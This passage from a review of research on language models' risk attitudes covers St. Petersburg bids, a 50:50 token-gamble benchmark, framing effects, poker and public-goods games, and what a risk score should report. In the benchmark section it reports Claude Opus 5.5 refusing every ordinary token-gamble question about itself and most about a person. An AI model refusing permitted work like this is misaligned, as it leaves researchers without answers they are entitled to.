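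The changes after the models read the strongest reports are too large for this explanation to account for. But the prompts in the last study included an instruction to use only the information provided, so a model that adopted the reported human attitude may just have been following that instruction.

When GPT-4o judged all the bets together instead of one at a time, the reported human behaviour affected its choices only where the gain and loss were equal. It no longer copied people when doing so would reduce expected value.

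These studies show that models can copy human choices from a prompt, but they don't show that models copy them from their training text. They also used only stated odds. Ge and colleagues found that outcome histories moved people towards expected value and conversational models away from it. This is some evidence against copying as the main cause of the format gap, because a model that had learned the human pattern for each format should have shifted in the same direction as people.

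### Cautious answers in the St. Petersburg game

An answer can look human even when the model doesn't respond to changes in the gamble as people do. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, examined this with a famous game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected value:

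(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The sum is infinite, yet people offer only small amounts to play. Most of the 28 models in the study did the same. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of them gave finite bids, and the median across all 28 was $10.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a payment of $2^20 if none came up heads. This version has an expected value of $21, and the median bids of 26 models matched it. Many models must therefore have offered more for the limited game than for the original, although the limited game never pays more and sometimes pays less.

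A likely explanation is that the models used expected value when it gave them a usable number and answered with a plausible small amount when it didn't. Something similar could happen with outcome histories if a model can't work out the average from a list. Its answer might then look cautious or human-like without reflecting any stable attitude to risk.

When the models were told to imagine being human, the researchers classified 27 of 112 response patterns at zero temperature as human-like, up from 13, but 73 stayed in the same non-human category. When asked for the expected value first, 23 of the 28 models still gave finite bids.

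Huang and colleagues had no matched human data and used earlier research to decide what counted as human-like. They acknowledge that their results don't identify the internal cause of the models' behaviour. They also excluded several models that couldn't calculate the game's expected value, so the selection favours models that can use the formula. No version presented the game as a list of past payoffs.

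### An experiment that could separate the causes

No one seems to have published an experiment that gives a model the same sample in several forms and asks for both the odds and a choice. It would need at least three forms, all introduced as records of past payoffs:

- The full list, such as 20 payoffs with 16 wins of $5,000 and 4 zeros.
- A frequency table showing $5,000 sixteen times and $0 four times.
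- Percentages, showing that 80% of the past payoffs were $5,000 and 20% were $0.

Before choosing, the model would report how often each payoff appeared and what odds it expects for the next draw. Both questions are necessary because a model can count correctly and still expect something different in future. Each cause predicts a different combination of results:

| Cause | Choices across the three forms | Reported counts and odds |
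|---|---|---|
| Faulty counting | The list differs from the other two | Wrong for the list, but the choice fits them |
| Recent or striking payoffs | The list differs from the other two | May be correct, but the choice doesn't fit them |
| Recalled human choices | Vary with the wording | Correct, but the choice doesn't fit them |
| Sampling error | All three agree | Match the sample, not the true odds |

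A model that reads the list with 16 wins and takes the sure $3,500 may have miscounted if it reports only 13 wins. If it reports 16 and expects a future win rate of 80%, miscounting can't explain the choice. The experimenter could then shuffle the list to check whether recent payoffs influenced the choice, and reword the question to check whether the model was recalling a pattern.

As in feedback experiments, some copies of the model should choose without answering the questions first. A fourth form should state the percentages as the true odds. Comparing choices under this form with choices when the same percentages describe past payoffs would show whether the model avoids gambles whose odds it has to infer.

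The test should use one model with its reasoning switched on and off, and many different lists rather than many repetitions of a few. With 400 lists and one answer to each form of each list, the standard error of the difference between two forms would be at most about 3.5 percentage points, assuming the answers to the two forms are unrelated. That would be small enough to detect a 10-point gap.

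## What risk benchmarks for language models measure

A risk benchmark condenses many choices into a few scores that people can use to compare models or predict how one will behave. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) built one at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and describe it in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They found that many of the newest models take the option with the higher expected value. But every gamble in the benchmark has stated odds of 50:50, so the result may not carry over to decisions with rare outcomes or unknown odds.

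### A certainty equivalent from 550 answers

In the basic test, the model chooses between a sure amount of tokens and a gamble with equal chances of 20 tokens and nothing. The tokens are points in a game and have no use outside it. The sure amount ranges from 5 to 15 tokens, and the model faces each of the eleven amounts 50 times. Mikaelson and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the share of sure choices at each amount. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the curve crosses 50%.

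Suppose a gamble has an expected value of 10 tokens, and a model always takes it when the sure amount is 9 tokens or less and never when it is 10 or more. The curve crosses 50% halfway between, at 9.5. The model takes the sure amount when the two options are equal, which loses no expected value. A model that gambled on ties would score 10.5. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore treat a score of about 9.5 as perfect risk neutrality. Their 95% interval for such a model runs from 9.02 to 9.98, because the switch can't be located more precisely with one-token steps.

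To compare gambles in different units, Mikaelson and colleagues rescale the certainty equivalent so that the worst payoff is 0, the best is 1 and the expected value is 0.5. A certainty equivalent of 9.5 tokens becomes 0.475. In a separate test with bare dollar gambles, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 0.475 and 0.479. Mikaelson and colleagues describe models in this range as mildly risk-averse, but a tendency to take the sure amount on ties could explain the whole difference between these two models' scores and 0.5.

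### Stability and consistency

Mikaelson and colleagues call a model stable if it makes the same choices when they repeat a question or change details that shouldn't matter. They call it consistent if its risk attitude stays the same when the task itself changes, for example when another person receives the payoff.

They measure stability under repetition by the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent, and stability under rewording by the largest difference between certainty equivalents across versions of the prompt. The versions include 37 rewrites (one in the style of a detective novel) and 31 added sentences (such as a remark that the Atlantic Ocean is widening). The table gives the results in tokens.

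| What varied | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.312 |
| Rewrites | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.860 |
| Added sentences | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.907 |
| Order of options | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 |
| Sure amounts shown together or separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.459 |
| Answer format | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.431 |

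All these numbers measure spread, so a higher number means a less stable model. The paper's definitions make this clear, and a caption in its appendix confirms it. Claude Opus 5 was therefore the least stable of the four, although the paper's text calls it "substantially more stable than the other models".

The rows for rewrites and added sentences leave out the most variable fifth of the versions, so about seven rewrites and six added sentences could have changed GPT-5.6's choices without affecting its zeros.

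The distinction between stability and consistency is partly a matter of judgement. One of the 31 sentences tells the model that its tokens convert to compute credits, but elsewhere in the benchmark, linking tokens to computing hardware counts as a change of task. The same reaction to computing resources could therefore count as instability in one part and inconsistency in the other.

### The trend from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6

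OpenAI's full-size models moved steadily towards risk neutrality on the 20-token gamble. The average certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller versions changed less steadily. GPT-4.1 mini scored 10.02 and GPT-5.4 nano only 7.06, but by GPT-5.6 all sizes were within half a token of neutrality. Stability improved over the same generations, with a few exceptions among the smaller models.

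Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the two changes have a common cause. A model that calculates the expected value and acts on it gets the same answer however the experimenter words the question. Results from the early models support this, because those models came closer to risk neutrality when they reasoned in writing before answering or when they saw all the sure amounts together, and both conditions make the calculation easier.

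However, a fixed rule can make a model's choices stable even when the model is not risk neutral. In scenarios where a low result had a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, models avoided the risk, and rewording the prompt barely changed their choices. When the prompt attached no such consequence, rewording shifted risk-averse choices much more.

Claude Opus 5 was an exception to the trend, as it was more cautious and less stable than the other leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 answered too few questions to be scored. It refused every question about tokens for itself and 69% of those about tokens for a person, even with no consequence attached. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 questions.

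Opus 5.5's refusals don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that the model shows more extreme risk aversion. On a question about an AI system's autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first, a difference that an attitude to the gamble can't explain. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the question's wording triggered the refusals, which a safety filter returned without a reason.

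### Larger stakes and other recipients

GPT-5.6's risk neutrality also weakened with large amounts of money. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 was risk neutral at $10, but at $10 million its certainty equivalent was about 8% below the expected value. It treated an even chance of $5 million or $15 million as equal to about $9.2 million for sure. The gap grew from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. The prompt included each gamble's expected value, so the lower certainty equivalents didn't come from failing to calculate it.

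Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, stayed close to risk neutral at every stake in this test. But with bare dollar gambles that could pay nothing, it took the sure amount at every level offered. The model's behavior in either test would have been a poor guide to its behavior in the other.

Five of the nine models in the main comparison changed their choices when someone else would receive the tokens. Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.10 tokens when it chose for itself, 7.98 when it chose for a person and 9.48 when it chose for another AI system. Kimi K3's was 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a person. GPT-5.6's was 9.50 in all three cases.

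Mikaelson and colleagues also told the models that their final tokens would determine extra processors, stronger steering towards helpful behaviour, or money for a person. Of the 42 comparisons that met their quality criteria, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards caution. GPT-5.6 didn't react. No one received anything, and Mikaelson and colleagues say they weren't trying to convince the models otherwise, so these results concern only described consequences.

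### Realistic decisions

The 13 realistic scenarios still offer a sure result or an even chance of two others, but they add a role and a purpose. In one, a manager of teachers' pensions chooses between a fund that returns 7% a year for a decade and one that returns either 12% or 2%. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the sure return to find where each model switched between the two funds.

Most models were close to risk neutral in nearly all the scenarios. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only about the pension fund. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six scenarios, especially when the choice concerned an AI system's own autonomy.

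The pension result depends on whether risk neutrality is defined over the annual return or the final sum. The benchmark sets the neutral point at 7%, the average of 12% and 2%. But over ten years, $1 grows to $3.11 at 12% and to $1.22 at 2%, for an average of $2.16. A sure return would have to be 8.0% a year to match that average. A model that was risk neutral about the final sum would therefore turn down a sure 7.5%, and the benchmark would score it as risk-seeking. Some models, mostly newer ones, calculated the final sum or another measure suited to investment.

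A certainty equivalent measures risk aversion only if the chooser wants more of the good, which may not hold in the autonomy scenario. In one version, an AI system could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the 14, although the gamble averages 45. It said that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake, and that a framework with possible errors was a bad one to work under. If this explanation is accurate, its score here mostly reflects a view about oversight.

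### What even odds leave untested

Two choosers with the same score on the 20-token gamble can treat rare events very differently. One might value tokens in proportion to their number but weight probabilities like Tversky and Kahneman's median student, with γ at 0.61. This chooser gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42 and so values the gamble at 8.4 tokens. Another chooser, who weights probabilities correctly but has a curved value function with σ at 0.80, also values it at 8.4 tokens.

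A 1% chance of 1,000 tokens also has an expected value of 10, but it is worth about 55 tokens to the person who distorts probabilities and about 3 to the person with the curved value function. The first person is strongly risk-seeking for this gamble and the second is strongly risk-averse, a difference that no number of 50:50 gambles between a prize and nothing would have revealed. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that gambles at even odds can't capture the full complexity of risk attitudes, and that unlikely but extreme outcomes may matter most for safety.

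The benchmark also states the odds. Ge and colleagues found that some open-weight reasoning models followed expected value closely when the odds were stated but departed far from it when they were given outcome histories instead. A high score on the benchmark wouldn't reveal that weakness. It also wouldn't reveal a habit of following the last outcome, which Horowitz and Plonsky found in feedback learning, because models don't see the payoff from one choice before making the next.

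### General risk neutrality or a recognised exercise

Newer models may be risk neutral in general, or they may have learned to recognise a prompt with two labelled options, a percentage and some amounts as an expected-value exercise. Both explanations predict the same score on the 20-token gamble, but they predict different choices in decisions that don't look like exercises.

The models' written explanations are evidence for recognition. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using other language models to classify the explanations. Among choices that followed expected value, 35% of GPT-4o's and 93% of GPT-5.6's came with an explanation that ignored the scenario. This share was also higher for the newer model in the other six families.

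Most of the older models could already calculate the expected value, and usually stated it even when they chose against it. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models are more inclined to act on the calculation. This explanation fits the GPT family less well, because GPT-4o stated an expected value in only 54% of its answers and GPT-5.6 in 94%. More frequent calculation may account for much of the change in that family.

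A model could also consider a scenario and then deliberately set it aside, which would be a better sign of a general attitude toward risk. The models that classified the explanations disagreed too often about which ones did this, so the result isn't usable. The explanations also may not show what produced the choices.

Neither account fits the results with large sums of money. A model that was risk neutral about money in general wouldn't grow more cautious as the stakes rose, and one only solving an exercise would have used the expected value printed in the prompt. Perhaps the format prompts the model to do a calculation, but a strong enough association, such as the one between pensions and prudence, can still override it.

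An experimenter could test this by keeping the scenario and removing the cue. One of the benchmark's scenarios offers a choice between a crop that yields 4 tonnes per hectare for certain and one that yields 7 or 1 with equal chances. The prompt could list 20 past harvests of each crop instead of giving percentages. A generally risk-neutral model should still choose the crop with the higher average. The model would also have to report both averages, to rule out miscounting.

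### From scenarios to bare mathematics

Older models' choices depended heavily on the story used to present the options. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models three options with the same expected value: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points. The stories ranged from a company merger to a naval crisis, and each had one version about gains and another about preventing losses.

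In a story about a championship match, the models took the riskiest option 86% of the time when their team was 15 points behind and 1% of the time when the score was level. The effect reversed in a story about changing careers, where the models took the safe option 87% of the time when facing decline and 42% of the time when facing an opportunity. The merger story showed little difference.

Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 the same problem in mathematical notation. In nearly every run, the answer was indifference, for both gains and losses. When he required a choice, all 399 valid answers were the sure option. Choosing the sure option when indifferent would also produce the score of 9.5 on the 20-token gamble.

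Payne concludes that the models' biases come from the language of the scenarios. But the mathematical version is weak evidence about attitudes, because o3's published answers assume a linear value function, which makes indifference the correct result. The stories also change the incentives as well as the language. With the score level and two minutes left, a sure half-point lead is probably enough to win, while the riskiest option fails three times in four. A team that is 15 points behind has almost nothing to lose. A coach who wanted to win, rather than to maximise points, could reasonably play safe when level and take risks when behind, as the models did.

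Two of Payne's models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, also appear in Mikaelson and colleagues' comparison of older and newer models. Context changed their certainty equivalents in 10 and 11 of the benchmark's 21 conditions, but changed their successors' in at most one. The newer models may therefore also be less sensitive to Payne's stories. His options would be a demanding test for them, because all three have the same expected value, so a model that calculates it has to decide on some other basis.

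### From choice tasks to games

Preferences measured in simple choice tasks can fail to predict what a model does in a game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested this for social and environmental preferences. It gave three open-weight models 15 choice tasks, such as dividing money, and had them play three games with a scripted partner.

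In one of the games, each player can keep tokens or contribute them to a common project. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner (invented figures). A player who contributes 10 tokens then has a net loss of 4, and the partner gains 8. A player who values both payoffs equally should contribute, while one who cares only about its own payoff should keep the tokens.

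In the choice tasks, all three models weighted their own and the other party's money about equally, but in the games, the fitted weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. Predictions from the choice tasks underestimated the models' own earnings in every game. Estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others, so the models weren't behaving erratically.

This experiment didn't measure risk attitudes, so it shows only that transfer can fail. A poker experiment comes closer to measuring them. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) seated six copies of the same model at a table and counted how often they voluntarily entered a hand. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most cautious of the six models tested, was in a group that entered about 18% to 23%.

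Slightly later models from the same two companies had nearly identical scores on the token gamble. This contrast suggests the gamble does not detect differences that affect play. But the two tests used different model versions, and a model may enter more hands because of how it judges the cards or its opponents rather than because of a taste for risk. At tables with six different models, GPT-5.4 won 31% of hands and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 8%.

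No one yet knows whether a benchmark score predicts what a model does as an agent, with real tools and real consequences. Mikaelson and colleagues leave testing this to future research. They cite Slama and colleagues (2026) and Gu and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models' stated preferences don't correlate strongly with their behaviour as agents.

### When a change of attitude is justified

A model that changes its risk attitude between contexts may be showing good judgement. Opus 5's stated reason for caution with the pension fund was that the fund owes fixed payments, so a shortfall would hurt teachers while a surplus would bring them little. GPT-5.6 was equally risk neutral with a person's tokens and its own, which would be a fault in an adviser whose client dislikes risk. Mikaelson and colleagues accept that consistency may be undesirable for this reason, although it makes a model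 easier to predict.

This defence doesn't apply to instability. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for the same gamble changed by 0.95 tokens when the options swapped places, and no client's interests could justify that change. The model's sensitivity to context may be partly good judgement and partly the same susceptibility to how options are presented.

To tell them apart, a benchmark would have to specify which attitude each context calls for. It could, for example, give the model a client with a stated attitude and check whether the model's choices match it. Abels and colleagues did something similar by telling models how much to value money, equality and the environment. The fitted preferences broadly matched the instructions in both the choice tasks and the games, though with clear departures. For many uses, how well a model follows such an instruction may matter more than the attitude it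 shows without one.

### What a report should state about a score

Suppose a report gives model M a risk score of 0.42 and calls the model "moderately risk-averse". Readers would need at least the following details to interpret the score, all of which are invented for this example.

| Detail | Entry for model M | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 50% chance of 20 tokens, otherwise nothing | The score doesn't cover rare outcomes or losses |
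| Scale | Certainty equivalent of 8.4 tokens, divided by 20 | On a scale from 5 to 15 tokens, the same 8.4 would score 0.34 |
| Neutral score | 0.475, if the model takes the sure amount on ties | The shortfall is 1.1 tokens, not 1.6 |
| Source of the odds | Stated in the prompt, without the expected value | With histories, the report must also say whether it scores against the true odds or the sample |
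| Model and settings | Exact version, temperature 1, no written reasoning | Reasoning first could move the score towards neutrality |
| Stability | 8.9 tokens with the sure option first, 7.9 with the gamble first | Nearly half the shortfall disappears in one order |
| Missing answers | 12% refused, mostly with the gamble first | The remaining answers may not be typical |
| Context | Tokens for the model itself, with no stated use | Choices for a person or with real money may differ |

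If the report also included estimates of curvature or loss aversion, it would have to show that the choices could identify those parameters. 50:50 gambles over gains cannot identify loss aversion.

From these details, a reader can conclude that M gives up a little expected value for certainty on one kind of gamble, and that the amount depends on the order of the options. An insurer that wanted M to price flood cover from 20 years of claims would learn almost nothing from the 0.42, because floods are rare and cause losses, and M would have to estimate their frequency from the record. The insurer would have to test M on enough claims records to include some without a flood.
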